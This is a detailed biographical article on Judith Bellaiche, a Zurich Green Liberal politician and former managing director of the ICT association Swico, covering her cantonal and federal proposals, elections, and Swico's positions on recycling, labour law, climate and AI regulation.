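# Judith Bellaiche: Zurich Green Liberal politician and former head of Swico

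## Who is Judith Bellaiche, and how did she reach the National Council?

Judith Bellaiche (also spelled Bellaïche), born in Lille on 2 February 1971, is a Swiss lawyer and a politician of the Green Liberal Party (GLP), a centrist party that combines environmental policy with market-friendly economics. She sat on the executive of Kilchberg, a municipality on Lake Zurich, from 2010 to 2018 and in the Cantonal Council, the parliament of the canton of Zurich, from 2011 to 2019. She entered the National Council, the lower house of the federal parliament, in December 2019 and lost her seat in the 2023 election. From May 2019 to 2024 she was managing director of Swico, the trade association of the Swiss information and communications technology (ICT) and internet industry. Swico also runs a recycling system for electronic devices. By May 2026 she was president of asut, the Swiss telecommunications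 association, according to a list of board members from the insurer La Mobilière (2026).

### Swiss politics and the Green Liberals

Switzerland has municipal, cantonal and federal levels of government. Politicians often rise through them in that order, and many hold office at two of them at once. Voters in each canton elect members of the 200-seat National Council for four years. Zurich, the most populous canton, filled 35 of the seats at the 2019 election. The seven-member Federal Council heads the federal executive.

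Most members of the Swiss parliament keep another job, which is why the Swiss call it a militia parliament. Parlamentsdienste's *Kurzbiografien und Porträts 2020 der Mitglieder des Nationalrates und des Ständerates* (2020), the handbook of members that parliament's own staff compile, lists a family doctor, a farmer, a bank director, a freelance programmer and the director of the Zurich chamber of commerce among that year's Zurich members. Bellaiche's entry gives Swico as her occupation and Swico's office as her address. Smartvote's *Judith Bellaiche*, her candidate profile for the 2023 election, lists her as both head of Swico and National Councillor. So it was not unusual by Swiss standards for a member to run an industry's association and vote on that industry's laws.

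Two parliamentary instruments recur in her career, the motion and the postulate. A motion obliges the Federal Council to act if both federal chambers pass it. A postulate needs the consent of only one chamber and obliges the Federal Council to examine a question and usually to report on it. The canton of Zurich has the same two instruments but only one chamber, the Cantonal Council, which uses a motion to instruct the cantonal government to do something and a postulate to ask it to. Once the government has reported on a postulate, the Cantonal Council either closes the matter or requires a supplementary report.

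The GLP began in Zurich. In 2004 Martin Bäumle, an atmospheric scientist who had led the canton's Greens since 1998, lost the party presidency to Balthasar Glättli, and Bäumle and his supporters left to found their own party. According to the handbook, Glättli became co-president of the Greens in June 2004, and Bäumle became president of the cantonal Green Liberals in July. A national party followed in 2007 and won 1.4% of the vote and three seats in the National Council that autumn. Four years later it won 5.4% and twelve seats.

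The Green Liberals' best-known proposal, a popular initiative to replace value-added tax with a tax on non-renewable energy, shows most clearly how the party combined "green" and "liberal" ideas. It aimed to make pollution more expensive and leave the rest to the market. In March 2015, 92% of voters rejected it, and in the federal election that autumn the party fell to 4.6% of the vote and lost five of its seats in the National Council.

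### From law and finance to Kilchberg

Bellaiche studied law, probably at the University of Basel, and later took an Executive MBA in general management at the University of St. Gallen. Some biographical accounts list a licentiate in law, the old Swiss equivalent of a master's degree, from Basel. RegHorizon's *Judith Bellaiche*, a short profile from her time in parliament, lists "a Master of Law and an Executive MBA from the University of St. Gallen", which could mean that both degrees came from there. The parliamentary handbook doesn't settle the question, since her entry, unlike those of many colleagues, gives no academic title. The phrase "from the University of St. Gallen" probably describes only the MBA, in which case the accounts agree.

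She began her career in finance and worked there for several years before co-founding a business. She therefore had some experience as a founder when she started to write proposals about the taxation of young companies.

Bellaiche began her political career in her home municipality of Kilchberg. In 2010 she joined its municipal council, the local executive, in which each member runs part of the administration. She served for eight years and was responsible for building construction, real estate and planning. For seven of those years she was also a member of the Cantonal Council.

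### Start-ups and a digital strategy in the Cantonal Council

The Cantonal Council (Kantonsrat) has 180 members and meets on Monday mornings. Its committees do much of the detailed work, and Bellaiche sat on the committee on economy and taxes. From 2015 to 2019 she also belonged to the conference where the party groups coordinate their business. Her economic proposals first dealt with start-ups and only later with digital policy.

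The first of them concerned an awkward consequence of the wealth tax. Swiss cantons tax private wealth every year, including shares in unlisted companies, which the tax office has to value. Zurich had begun to base the value on financing rounds. Suppose an investor pays one million francs for a tenth of a young company. That price values the whole company at ten million, so a founder who holds the other nine tenths has shares worth nine million francs on paper. But the investor's million went to the company, so the founder has no new money to pay the tax.

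In May 2016 the canton's finance department announced that it would stand by this practice. On 23 May three GLP members, Bellaiche, Hauri and Zeugin (2016), demanded in the motion *Besteuerung von Start-Ups* that the government change it. They wanted the tax on founders and owners to reflect how a start-up actually develops and what it can bear. A capital increase alone should neither trigger the tax nor determine the taxable amount. They also wanted the government to examine taxing founders at the "exit", when they sell and have the money to pay.

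The founders got most of what they wanted. Before the end of the year, the finance department dropped the disputed practice and returned to its earlier way of valuing young companies, Fintechnews reported. It is hard to tell how much the motion contributed, since it was one of several sources of pressure. The report is also a statement by the campaigners themselves, four groups of founders, investors and start-up promoters together with the GLP, who naturally emphasise their own efforts. A separate postulate on the valuation of newly founded companies, which has the next number in the council's register, was also under consideration. The government answered it on 15 November 2016, and it appears on a 2017 agenda of the Kantonsrat Zürich.

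Her second start-up proposal was broader and fared worse. In *Start-up-Wirtschaftsregion Zürich*, Zeugin, Bellaiche and Hauri (2017) asked the government in June 2017 to improve conditions so that the canton would become an international start-up centre. They argued that Zurich had almost everything it needed (the technical university ETH, the University of Zurich, the universities of applied sciences, a nearby airport, a strong economy) but that things were still sluggish. The council passed the postulate on to the government that October.

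Two years later, the government reported back in Regierungsrat Zürich's *Beschluss des Kantonsrates zum Postulat KR-Nr. 159/2017 betreffend Start-up-Wirtschaftsregion Zürich* (2019) and proposed closing the postulate. The committee on economy and taxes wasn't satisfied, and in June 2020 it voted 12 to 3 to ask for a supplementary report. In March 2021 the minority, from the liberal party FDP, withdrew its motion to close the matter. The government did have a decent argument. The committee's president told the Kantonsrat Zürich that 47 of the country's top 100 start-ups in one ranking were in the canton, more than anywhere else. In September 2021 the government submitted the supplementary report and again proposed closing the postulate. A request as broad as "improve the conditions" makes it easy for a government to answer that conditions are already good, whereas the tax motion had targeted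 a specific problem with one rule.

Bellaiche turned to digital policy proper on 26 March 2018, when she submitted two postulates. In the first, *Digitalstrategie für den Kanton*, Bellaiche, Alder and Hauri (2018) asked for a single digital strategy above the level of the individual departments. They granted that the government had understood the importance of the subject and that several departments had started their own projects, but they wanted the strategy to cover every area for which the government is responsible, not only the administration.

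The other postulate, *Digitalbeirat* (Bellaiche, Alder and Mäder, 2018), dealt with the people who would have to write and carry out such a plan. It proposed a digital advisory board for the government and its administration, arguing that the militia system and the structure of the administration make complex tasks, above all digital transformation, hard to manage. This argument is more interesting than the usual call for more digitalisation because it attributes the problem to a shortage of expertise inside Swiss institutions and proposes to bring that expertise in from outside.

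The government was willing to accept both, but in August 2018 another member of the council, Erika Zahler, moved to reject them, so the council had to debate and vote. It did so on 24 February 2020, almost two years after Bellaiche had submitted the texts. By then she was in the National Council in Bern, and her party colleague Christa Stünzi had taken over as first signatory and argued for them in her place, according to the minutes in Kantonsrat Zürich's *Digitalstrategie für den Kanton* (2020).

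The government submitted its report on the strategy postulate in January 2022. On 30 October 2023, the responsible committee unanimously recommended that the council close the postulate as dealt with, according to Kantonsrat Zürich's *Digitalstrategie für den Kanton* (2023). This was five years and seven months after the postulate was submitted. The committee's unanimity suggests that no party thought the government had ignored the request. It is weaker evidence that the postulate caused the canton's digital plans, since departments were already working on the subject when Bellaiche wrote it.

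### The 2019 election

In Zurich's cantonal election in March 2019, the Green Liberals gained nine seats and rose to 23, according to Kantonsrat Zürich's *Legislaturbericht 2019–2023*, while the right-wing Swiss People's Party (SVP) lost nine. Climate policy was the main political issue at the time, and both green parties entered the federal campaign expecting to gain.

Bellaiche took over at Swico in May, and on 25 June her party nominated her for the National Council, in fifth place on its Zurich list. Organisator's *Swico Managing Director nominated for the National Council* (2019) called the place "hopeful", which was about right, since the GLP held three Zurich seats and one of its three members was stepping down. List order also matters less in Swiss elections than in many countries, because voters can strike out names or write a candidate's name twice, and a party's seats go to its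 candidates with the most personal votes.

Her stated aims concerned economic and digital policy. "Digitization needs a permanent place on the political agenda," she told Organisator, and she promised to work for progressive rules that would keep Switzerland attractive as a place for innovation. She also wanted to promote and defend Swico's recycling system for digital devices and the principle behind it, that industry should take responsibility voluntarily. The article reads like an announcement from Swico, whose president welcomed her candidacy, and it presents her possible election as a gain for the ICT industry. Voters who read it could at least see whose interests she would be close to. Her programme overlapped almost completely with that of Swico, her new employer, though the cantonal postulates of 2018 show that she had taken up digital policy before she had the job.

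On 20 October the GLP won 14.0% of the vote in the canton, 5.8 percentage points more than in 2015, and doubled its seats from three to six. Heer (2025) reports in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik* that 966 candidates ran on 32 lists in what the press had called the climate election, and that the Green Party's share rose even more, by 7.2 points to 14.1%, also bringing it three extra seats. The SVP and the Social Democrats lost two seats each.

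The GLP owed some of its success to a list alliance with three smaller centre parties. Its 14.0% of the vote was equivalent to 4.9 of the 35 seats, but it won six. The four parties counted as one in the first distribution of seats, then divided their seats among themselves. Together they had 23.3% of the vote and took eight seats, two of which went to the GLP's partners. On its own, the GLP would probably have won five.

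Zurich's Green Liberals gained three seats and one of their sitting members retired, so four newcomers entered the National Council: Bellaiche, Corina Gredig, Jörg Mäder and Barbara Schaffner. All four came straight from the Cantonal Council. Mäder, a freelance programmer, had signed the postulate for a digital advisory board with Bellaiche the year before. Nicola Forster, who led the cantonal party together with Gredig, narrowly missed being elected. Bellaiche took her seat on 2 December 2019, seven months into her job at Swico.

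## What did Bellaiche do in the National Council, and why did she lose her seat?

When Bellaiche arrived in Bern, the Green Liberals held sixteen of the National Council's 200 seats and needed larger parties' support to pass anything. Most of the chamber's committees have 25 members, and the party groups share the places in proportion to their size, according to the Swiss Parliament's *Faktenblatt Kommissionen*. A group of sixteen could expect about two places on each. Committees meet behind closed doors, so the proposals a member submitted are usually the clearest public record of what she wanted. Bellaiche's covered European digital law, the surveillance of private messages, population growth and the law on sexual offences. She took up start-ups, her oldest subject, through an informal group of members.

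### Help for start-ups, and a visa for founders

The pandemic reached Switzerland less than three months after she took her seat. In March 2020 the federal government began to guarantee emergency bank loans, capped for most firms at 10% of annual turnover. The cap suited a restaurant or a garage better than a start-up, which may employ a dozen people for years before it sells much. A young company with a turnover of 200,000 francs could borrow 20,000, probably less than a month's wages.

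Bellaiche was among the politicians who called for help for such firms, and an SRF report of 7 April 2020 brought the demand to a national audience. Later that month the Federal Council announced a separate scheme for start-ups, with the federal government and the cantons jointly guaranteeing loans of up to one million francs. Her influence on this decision is hard to judge because founders and investors were also calling for aid. One reasonable objection to such aid was that many start-ups fail even in good years, so a public guarantee can end up covering risks that private investors chose to take. The scheme partly addressed this by making the cantons carry 35% of the guarantee, which gave them a reason to look closely at the firms they backed.

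Bellaiche also launched the Parliamentary Group for Startups and Entrepreneurship with Andri Silberschmidt, an FDP member from Zurich. Members of the Swiss parliament can form such groups on any subject. The groups cannot vote or submit proposals, so they bring together members of different parties and people from the field, in the hope that some of the members will later support the same proposal. The podcast Swisspreneur, in *Judith Bellaiche: Priming Switzerland For Risk And Success* (2021), presented the group as a cross-party effort to improve conditions for start-ups. Bellaiche said there that its strength would depend on support from every party, and that Switzerland needed "an appetite for risk and for success".

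The group's first aim was a start-up visa. Founders from the EU and EFTA, the small trade bloc to which Switzerland belongs, can move to the country freely. Founders from elsewhere need one of a limited number of permits and must convince the authorities that their business will benefit the Swiss economy, which is difficult to show for a company that doesn't yet exist. The business federation economiesuisse had argued for such a visa in *Internationaler Wettbewerb um Jungunternehmen* (2020), a few months before the podcast. Many countries, a good number of them European, had started visa programmes for founders over the previous ten years, but Switzerland had none. An Indian or American graduate could therefore find it easier to start a company in a neighbouring country.

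The main obstacle was immigration policy. Since 2014 the Swiss constitution has required annual limits on immigration, and any visa that admitted founders outside those limits would have to get around that rule. The Federal Council met this problem with a narrower proposal, which would have exempted foreigners from outside the EU and EFTA if they held a Swiss university degree and their work was of great scientific or economic interest. In the autumn of 2023 the Council of States, the upper house of parliament, sent the bill back and told the government to find a solution compatible with the constitution, according to digitalswitzerland's *Rückblick Herbstsession Ständerat* (2023). Exempting founders who had never lived in Switzerland would have been harder to defend than exempting graduates whom the country had already paid to educate.

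A visa within the limits would have avoided the constitutional problem but helped founders less, since they would still have competed with other applicants for the same permits. The *Positionspapier Startup Agenda Schweiz*, a list of demands from the start-up scene, is more modest and calls for faster, digital permit procedures for founders and their employees. This would shorten the wait but not increase the number of permits. When Bellaiche spoke to Swisspreneur in March 2021, the visa was still an aim of the group and not yet a bill.

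### A Swiss voice in European digital law

In 2021 she turned to the EU's digital rules. The European Commission had recently proposed three large laws. The Digital Services Act sets duties for online platforms, such as how they must deal with illegal content. The Digital Markets Act restricts what the largest platforms may do to competitors and business customers. The AI Act regulates artificial intelligence according to the risk of its use. Swiss companies that serve customers in the EU have to comply with such laws, although Switzerland, as a non-member, has no vote on them.

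Bellaiche's motion, number 21.3676, would have obliged the Federal Council to take a position on these laws and to actively represent Switzerland's interests as a trading partner of the EU. She proposed it because she feared a growing gap between Switzerland and other economies, according to her profile at RegHorizon. The Federal Council recommended that parliament reject it. Bellaiche disagreed, according to an agenda of the Swiss Parliament, so the motion needed a vote.

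The National Council took two years to vote on the motion, and passed it in May 2023. digitalswitzerland, an association that promotes the country's digital development, regularly tells members of parliament its position on parliamentary business. Its *Rückblick Sondersession 2023* (2023) welcomed the decision under a headline saying that Switzerland must not be a mere onlooker. The Council of States rejected the motion that autumn, ending it.

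By then the motion had lost much of its point. The EU had adopted the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act in the autumn of 2022, so even the National Council's vote came too late to influence their text. Only the AI Act was still under negotiation. It is also doubtful that a Swiss position would have counted for much in Brussels at any stage, since the member states and the European Parliament already had trouble agreeing with each other. But Switzerland's best chance to be heard was in 2021, when all three laws were still drafts.

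The motion also brought artificial intelligence into her parliamentary record, although AI was not its main subject. digitalswitzerland's summary from May 2023 mentions the two platform laws but not the AI Act, while its list from that autumn includes all three. Bellaiche thus wanted the government to work out a position on AI and try to be heard, as she did on platforms, but she did not propose any AI rules in the motion. Other members took up the subject more directly in the spring of 2023, when chatbots had made it topical. Marcel Dobler of the FDP submitted a postulate on AI in March. Bellaiche's party colleague François Pointet asked the government on 8 March about a national research programme on disinformation and pointed to deepfakes, according to a list of AI proposals in HKB's *KI Rolle der Politik*.

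### Against the scanning of private messages

Her most successful vote concerned another European plan. In May 2022 the Commission proposed a regulation against the sexual abuse of children online, which would require providers to detect, report and remove such material. Detection in private messages was controversial. To find illegal pictures in chats, a provider has to check the pictures people send, even when nobody suspects the sender of anything. If a service encrypts messages end to end, the provider can't read them in transit, so it would have to check them on the user's phone before encryption. Opponents called the plan "chat control".

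Bellaiche's motion 22.4113, from the same year, would have obliged the Federal Council to protect people in Switzerland from such scanning if the regulation came into force. digitalswitzerland's *Ausblick Sommersession 2023 Nationalrat* (2023) explains this condition, which matters because the EU law did not yet exist. She based the demand on the right to privacy in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 13 of the Swiss constitution, which digitalswitzerland's *Ausblick Herbstsession 2023 Nationalrat* (2023) cites.

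The argument for the motion was that a legitimate purpose does not justify watching everyone. The Swiss Times' *The Federal Council Should Protect the Population from EU Surveillance* (2023) reports two replies from the Federal Council. The first was that the regulation's final form was still unclear, so parliament would be instructing the government to act against an unknown text. The second, from the justice minister, Elisabeth Baume-Schneider, was that the Commission's proposal did not provide for continuous, arbitrary surveillance by the state.

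The minister's second point was correct, since private companies would do the scanning, but it was a weak reply to the motion. A law can compel a company to search everyone's messages and pass on what it finds, and it makes little difference to the people being searched who runs the software. The point about timing was better, although Bellaiche had allowed for it by making the duty depend on the regulation coming into force.

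On 25 September 2023 the National Council passed the motion by 144 votes to 24, with 21 abstentions. (The Swiss Times gives 114 votes in favour, but the official record has 144.) The Swiss Parliament's *Chat-Kontrolle. Schutz vor anlassloser dauernder Massenüberwachung* (2023) lists yes votes from all 39 Social Democrats who took part, 52 members of the SVP group and 24 members of the Centre group. The Social Democrats and the SVP seldom agree, and they probably had different reasons for supporting the motion, since the SVP distrusts rules from Brussels and the left has long opposed state surveillance.

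The FDP cast 20 of the 24 votes against the motion, including that of Dobler, one of its best-known members on digital matters. Silberschmidt, who had launched the start-up group with Bellaiche, was one of six in the FDP group to vote yes. Twenty Greens abstained and nine supported the motion, including Bäumle's old rival Balthasar Glättli.

Bellaiche, a member of a small party, had won three quarters of the votes even though the government advised against the text. It still had to pass the Council of States, where her motion on European digital law had just failed.

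### A Switzerland of ten million

Bellaiche had meanwhile submitted two postulates outside digital policy. One asked for monitoring of the reform of the law on sexual offences. Tamara Funiciello, a Social Democrat, and Raphaël Mahaim, a Green, submitted postulates with the same title and neighbouring numbers. Members of different parties often do this to show that an idea has broad support. A later agenda of the Swiss Parliament shows that Bellaiche's colleague Katja Christ took over her postulate after she left.

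The other postulate, number 23.3042, lasted longer. In the Federal Statistical Office's main scenario, the Swiss population grows from about nine million, its size when she wrote, to ten million. The SVP was turning the ten million figure into a slogan against immigration. On 1 March 2023 Bellaiche asked the Federal Council to treat the growth as a planning task instead and develop a "positive vision" of a Switzerland of ten million people.

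She argued that some people were deliberately using the scenario to stir up fear, and that the number was a problem only if the country failed to adapt its supplies and infrastructure. She thought it was no longer enough to watch events and react to each crisis. She wanted a report with planning targets and concrete measures for basic supplies, housing, transport, schools, health care and pensions. The report should also cover what the measures would cost and how growth would affect prosperity.

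The Federal Council agreed to take up the request in its programme for the 2023–2027 legislative period and recommended accepting the postulate. The National Council accepted it on 14 June 2023.

The Federal Council answered on 26 November 2025, two years after she had lost her seat. Its answer, *Demografische Entwicklung der Schweiz* (2025), covers ten policy areas, four more than she had named, and sets out the challenges, opportunities and existing planning instruments in each. The Federal Council considered those instruments adequate in most areas. It saw more to do in health care, in protecting the best farmland and in pensions, where it said reforms were necessary by the end of the 2020s.

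But the Federal Council declined to draw up the vision. It said that the result would rest on too many uncertain assumptions, and that a fixed image was a poor way to show developments that differ so much between fields. That is a fair objection to a forecast, but it is less convincing here because Bellaiche had asked the government to assume a population of ten million and say what the country would need. Engineers and pension funds routinely make assumptions of that kind.

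On the substance, the government came closer to her view. It expected ageing to slow the growth of output per head, and immigration for work to partly offset this. It also named rising demand for housing, transport and energy as drawbacks of a growing population. The report also covers digital technology, which her postulate had not requested, and describes it as a chance to ease the pressure in four of the ten areas, including health care and employment.

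On 1 April 2026, the Federal Council declared in *Motionen und Postulate der eidgenössischen Räte im Jahr 2025* (2026) that it had fulfilled the request in Bellaiche's postulate, which the National Council had accepted on 14 June 2023, and asked parliament to close it. By then the debate had moved to a popular initiative to limit the permanent resident population, due for a vote on 14 June 2026. *10-Millionen-Schweiz*, from easyvote, gave young voters a summary of the arguments before the vote.

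### The 2023 election

Bellaiche stood for re-election on 22 October 2023, less than four weeks after the vote on chat control, with the slogan of innovating instead of regulating. The slogan was consistent with her work for start-ups and her opposition to the scanning of messages. It was less consistent with her motion on European law, in which she accepted that regulation was coming and wanted Switzerland to have a say in it.

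The mood had changed since the climate election of 2019. The SVP campaigned on immigration and gained, while both green parties lost. Nationally, the Green Liberals' share of the vote fell only from 7.8% to 7.6%, but they went from sixteen seats to ten. In Zurich, their share dropped from 14.0% to roughly 12%, and their seats from six to four.

The Green Liberals' loss of two seats in 2023 was large relative to their loss of votes because a list alliance had given them more than their proportional share of seats in 2019. In 2023, their 12% of the vote corresponded to a little more than four of the canton's 36 seats, which is about what they won.

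All six of the canton's sitting Green Liberals were still in the chamber for the September vote. Smartvote shows Bellaiche sixth on the party's list, one place lower than in 2019. Bäumle, Gredig and Schaffner kept their National Council seats, and Tiana Moser won a seat in the Council of States that November. Bellaiche and Mäder lost their seats.

Moser's move let a fifth candidate from the list enter the National Council, so there were five places for six sitting members and only one of them had to leave. A second lost out because Patrick Hässig, who had not been a member before, finished ahead of both Bellaiche and Mäder. The party's losses put Bellaiche's seat in danger, and she would very probably have kept it if the party had won six seats again. But personal votes decided which members left, and at least five of her fellow candidates had more than she did.

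## How did Bellaiche lead Swico, and what has she done since?

Bellaiche succeeded Jean-Marc Hensch as managing director of Swico in May 2019. She ran the association throughout her nearly four years in the National Council and kept the job when she lost her seat in October 2023.

### An association with a recycling system

Swico's members make, import and sell hardware, write software, host websites and provide IT services, consulting and digital marketing. They include start-ups as well as established companies. Swico's press release *VREG Revision* (2020) reports more than 650 member companies with about 56,000 employees in Switzerland and a combined annual turnover of 40 billion francs. By July 2024, Swico had more than 750 members.

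The managing director runs the office and speaks for the association but does not set its policy alone. For example, the board decided Swico's position on climate law, and the members had to approve a merger. So when Bellaiche's name appears on a press release, she was defending the position, but it may not have been her idea.

Swico's recycling system is funded by a small contribution included in the price of each new device, whereas trade associations usually rely on members' fees. Someone who buys a laptop pays for its disposal in advance and can later hand it in at one of 6,000 collection points. By 2020, more than 670 companies, covering 90% of the market, had signed the agreement behind the system. According to a Swico brochure, running the system takes only 3% of the contributions, and taxpayers pay nothing.

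### The dispute over recycling

Companies join the system voluntarily, which is also its weak point. A company that stays out pays nothing, but its devices still end up at the collection points, and other companies' customers pay for their disposal. Foreign online retailers that ship to Switzerland were the main worry.

The Federal Office for the Environment argued that these free riders left gaps in the funding, and the government drafted a new ordinance on electronic waste. According to a legal opinion published by Swico, the main change was to make a state disposal fee the rule and industry systems the exception. Until then, the law had left the financing to each industry.

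In August 2020, Bellaiche led the campaign against the plan, which she called a nationalisation of a successful system and "a fatal signal to business and consumers". Swico cited a Swiss recycling rate of 95%, compared with 35% in Europe and 20% worldwide, and argued that the draft violated the constitutional right to economic freedom.

Bellaiche also said that the draft met none of the government's own conditions, as Alina Brack (2020) reported in *Swico warnt vor Recycling-Verstaatlichung*. The Federal Council had criticised the Council of States motion behind the plan as a massive expansion of the bureaucracy with no added benefit, but had agreed to act if the result was a better system, made foreign online retailers pay, and involved as little administration as possible. The condition on foreign retailers mattered most, because free-riding was the existing system's one serious fault.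 Swico said that the draft contained an open admission that it would not solve this problem, in which case the state would have taken over a working system without fixing that fault.

Swico's claim that the system saved 38 million tonnes of CO2 in ten years is hard to believe. That would be 3.8 million tonnes a year, or 7 to 8% of all Swiss greenhouse gas emissions at the time, from a system that handled old computers and televisions. Swico also stood to lose the activity for which the public knew it best under the reform. Bellaiche explained that it could not become the planned state organisation because it was not independent of the manufacturers.

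She found support outside Swico. Christian Zeyer, the director of Swisscleantech, a business association that campaigns for climate protection, thought the existing system worked and should continue. Swico also formed an alliance with the foundations that recycle household appliances and lamps, and made the free riders its top priority.

The industry system survived. In 2026 the government was consulting on rules for recognising industry organisations and regulating the contributions of companies that don't belong to them, and Swico responded as a directly affected organisation. The rules are close to what the alliance had wanted, because the industry would keep handling collection and the state would make free riders contribute. They also give up part of the voluntary principle that Bellaiche had defended, since companies would be legally required to pay into a system they never joined.

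### A yes to the CO2 Act

Eight months after the recycling campaign began, Swico came out in favour of the revised CO2 Act, which went to a popular vote on 13 June 2021. The act aimed to cut emissions further by 2030, mainly through financial incentives. For example, frequent flyers would have paid more, while building renovations and charging stations would have received support, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *CO2 Act*.

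According to Swico's *Digitalisierungsbranche stellt sich hinter das CO2-Gesetz* (2021), the board supported the law because it considered it liberal, as it relied on incentives instead of bans and charged those who caused the emissions. The board also liked the plan to put part of the revenue into an innovation fund. Swico conceded that digitalisation was increasing its own industry's energy demand.

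Bellaiche called this support "a natural extension" of the industry's sense of responsibility. That is a stretch, since a compulsory levy is the opposite of what Swico meant by responsibility in the recycling dispute. She could have made a better case by arguing that electronics already had a working voluntary system, while no such system made air passengers pay for their emissions. The position certainly suited a Green Liberal, because her party had wanted to tax pollution since its failed energy initiative, and the CO2 Act applied a much milder version of that idea.

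Voters rejected the law with 51.6% against, a result that Moneycab, a Swiss business news site, called surprising. Like Swico, the Swiss Bankers Association regretted the result, in *Switzerland's rejection of the CO2 Act is a blow to climate protection* (2021). In June 2023 voters accepted a different climate law that included no new levies.

### Uber and working hours

Swico took a more predictable line on labour law. Swiss law treats workers as either employed or self-employed, which determines who pays the social insurance contributions and who bears the risk when earnings fall. Uber regarded its drivers as self-employed, and in July 2020 Swico sided with the company under a headline about Uber strengthening entrepreneurial freedom. "Clinging to rigid definitions does not do justice to the opportunities of digitalisation," Bellaiche said, according to Moneycab.

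The courts kept to the existing definitions. A Geneva court ruled that Uber drivers working there were employees, and in 2022 the Federal Supreme Court dismissed Uber's appeal. TaxiPoint's *Uber loses appeal as Swiss Federal Supreme Court rules firm as an employer* reports that the court found the cantonal ruling was not arbitrary. Bellaiche had a point, because some drivers want to choose their hours and work for several platforms, and neither category fits them well. But a more flexible definition doesn't settle who pays for a driver's pension and accident insurance.

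In September 2021 Swico made a related complaint about working hours. Swiss law limits most office staff to 45 hours a week, and the government was preparing an exception for managers and specialists in certain industries. Moneycab reported that Swico objected that the draft missed its aim, because these people still could not choose when they worked. In July 2023 a model based on annual instead of weekly hours took effect for some senior staff in consulting, auditing and fiduciary firms.

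Swico described this as a fight for employees' self-determination. An association of companies is an awkward advocate for that, because employers also gain when a project team can work sixty hours before a deadline. Still, the case for flexibility is easier to make for software specialists, who are well paid and can usually find another job, than for drivers.

### A merger and ten points

Associations representing the Swiss digital economy were merging. ICTswitzerland merged with digitalswitzerland in autumn 2020, and Swico, which Bellaiche led, congratulated them. The following spring, Swico proposed merging with smama, another industry association, to represent the industry's interests more forcefully. The members approved the merger in May 2021. Only 93 of the 541 companies entitled to vote took part, so the merger probably stirred little opposition or excitement.

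Nine days after that result became public, Swico presented its most ambitious programme under Bellaiche. The pandemic had exposed how badly parts of the Swiss state handled data, above all in public health. Swico's *Die Schweiz verpasst den digitalen Anschluss* ("Switzerland is falling behind digitally", 2021) argued that politicians had played down or ignored the problem for years. The programme had ten points and 32 ideas and demands, three of which Swico wanted to advance by the autumn.

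The first priority was digital education, including programming in school curricula. The cantons are responsible for education, so Swico appealed to members of all 26 cantonal parliaments to submit a coordinated proposal. It also planned a representative survey of what people wanted from digital public services. The third priority was Switzerland's position towards the EU. Swico argued that the country depended so heavily on foreign technology companies that it had lost more sovereignty in technology than with any other traded good, and that others made the rules without its participation.

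Swico's *10 Punkte-Programm zur Digitalisierung* also called for rules that don't single out particular technologies and have no "Swiss finish", the Swiss expression for national rules that go further than international ones. At the same time, it demanded a more active state, with public investment in digital infrastructure, more digital expertise in the administration and open government data. The demand for more expertise resembles Bellaiche's 2018 cantonal postulate for a digital advisory board.

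### Managing director and lawmaker

When it made Europe a priority in May 2021, Swico said it would launch a parliamentary proposal demanding that the Federal Council take up the relevant digital questions. Bellaiche made that demand the same year in a motion on European digital law. She was both a member of parliament and Swico's managing director, so Swico, unlike most associations, did not have to find a sympathetic member to submit the text.

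When her party nominated Bellaiche in 2019, Swico's president, Andreas Knöpfli, told Organisator, "We can make good use of the reinforcement in Bern." RegHorizon described her as building a bridge between politics and the industry.

Swiss law permits this combination and relies on disclosure. Members of the federal parliament must report their occupation, employer and board seats when they take office and at the start of each year, and parliament publishes the list. If a matter directly affects their personal interests, they must also mention this when they speak about it in the chamber or in committee. They may still vote on ordinary legislation, and they do not have to publish their salaries.

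Bellaiche's connection to Swico was very public. Disclosure lets voters judge a member's motives, but only for what they can see. Committee meetings are closed, so a member who is also an association's managing director can argue there for the association's wording, while other lobbyists need an invitation.

The usual defence is that a militia parliament needs members who know an industry from the inside. This is more convincing for digital policy than for most subjects, because few members of parliament knew much about it. It is weaker for the motion on European law, because whether Switzerland should seek a say in Brussels is a political question, and Swico's members had a commercial interest in the answer.

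Her influence also had limits, since the motion failed in the Council of States. Some of her other proposals, such as the one on the law on sexual offences, had little to do with the ICT industry. The opposition to chat control protected users' private messages and could also have spared Swiss providers from having to scan them.

Bellaiche may also have brought ideas from her parliamentary work to Swico. On 3 October 2023, seven months after her postulate on a Switzerland of ten million people, Swico warned that people were underestimating the effects of demographic change on economic output and companies' staff planning, according to Moneycab. But the industry was short of specialists and so had its own reason to care about the subject. The timing alone doesn't show that Swico took it up because of her.

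### Digital ethics and artificial intelligence

In February 2021, Swico published guest contributions on digital ethics by ten experts. They addressed questions such as what happens when nobody can tell a fabricated recording from a real one, or when machines make decisions that affect people's lives. Bellaiche opened the publication in conversation with Doris Leuthard, a former Federal Councillor who was president of the Swiss Digital Initiative, according to the initiative's *Why Digital Ethics is becoming increasingly Important* (2021).

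A charter on the ethical use of data followed the same year. Its 24 commitments cover four stages of a company's work with data: creation or acquisition, storage, analysis and use, according to an overview by Swico (2021). Swico had adapted the charter from the code of the Swiss Alliance for Data-Intensive Services. It also offered a digital ethics check, with recommendations and guidelines that start-ups could use to examine their products and algorithms, Handelszeitung reported.

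These tools apply the principle of the recycling system, that an industry should take responsibility before the state compels it to. The principle is much harder to apply to ethics. Empa, a federal research institute, regularly audits the recycling, and an auditor can count the printers a company takes back. Outsiders have much more difficulty establishing whether a company has used its customers' data fairly, and a company that breaks a voluntary promise may never face consequences.

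In January 2024, Swico's Digital Ethics Circle published a leaflet on the ethical problems of generative AI systems such as ChatGPT. It came out six weeks before Bellaiche announced her departure and was the association's last notable publication on AI under her as managing director. Her best-documented position on regulation remains her 2021 motion on European digital law, which included the AI Act.

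Swico's main statement on AI, *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Schweiz*, appeared in July 2024, after Bellaiche had announced her departure and shortly before her successor started. Adrian Müller, by then president, and Simon Ruesch, the head of legal and public affairs, signed the foreword, so the paper represents Swico's position rather than her own views. Swico argues that Switzerland needs no separate AI law, because existing laws already cover most of the concerns and parliament can amend them where they fall short. It cites critics who think the EU's AI Act hampers innovation, and prefers the looser American and British approaches of the time.

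The paper maintained the 2021 opposition to rules for a single technology, but its emphasis on Europe was different. Bellaiche had wanted Switzerland to be involved while the EU wrote its laws. By July 2024 the AI Act was finished, and Swico presented Switzerland's distance from it as an advantage.

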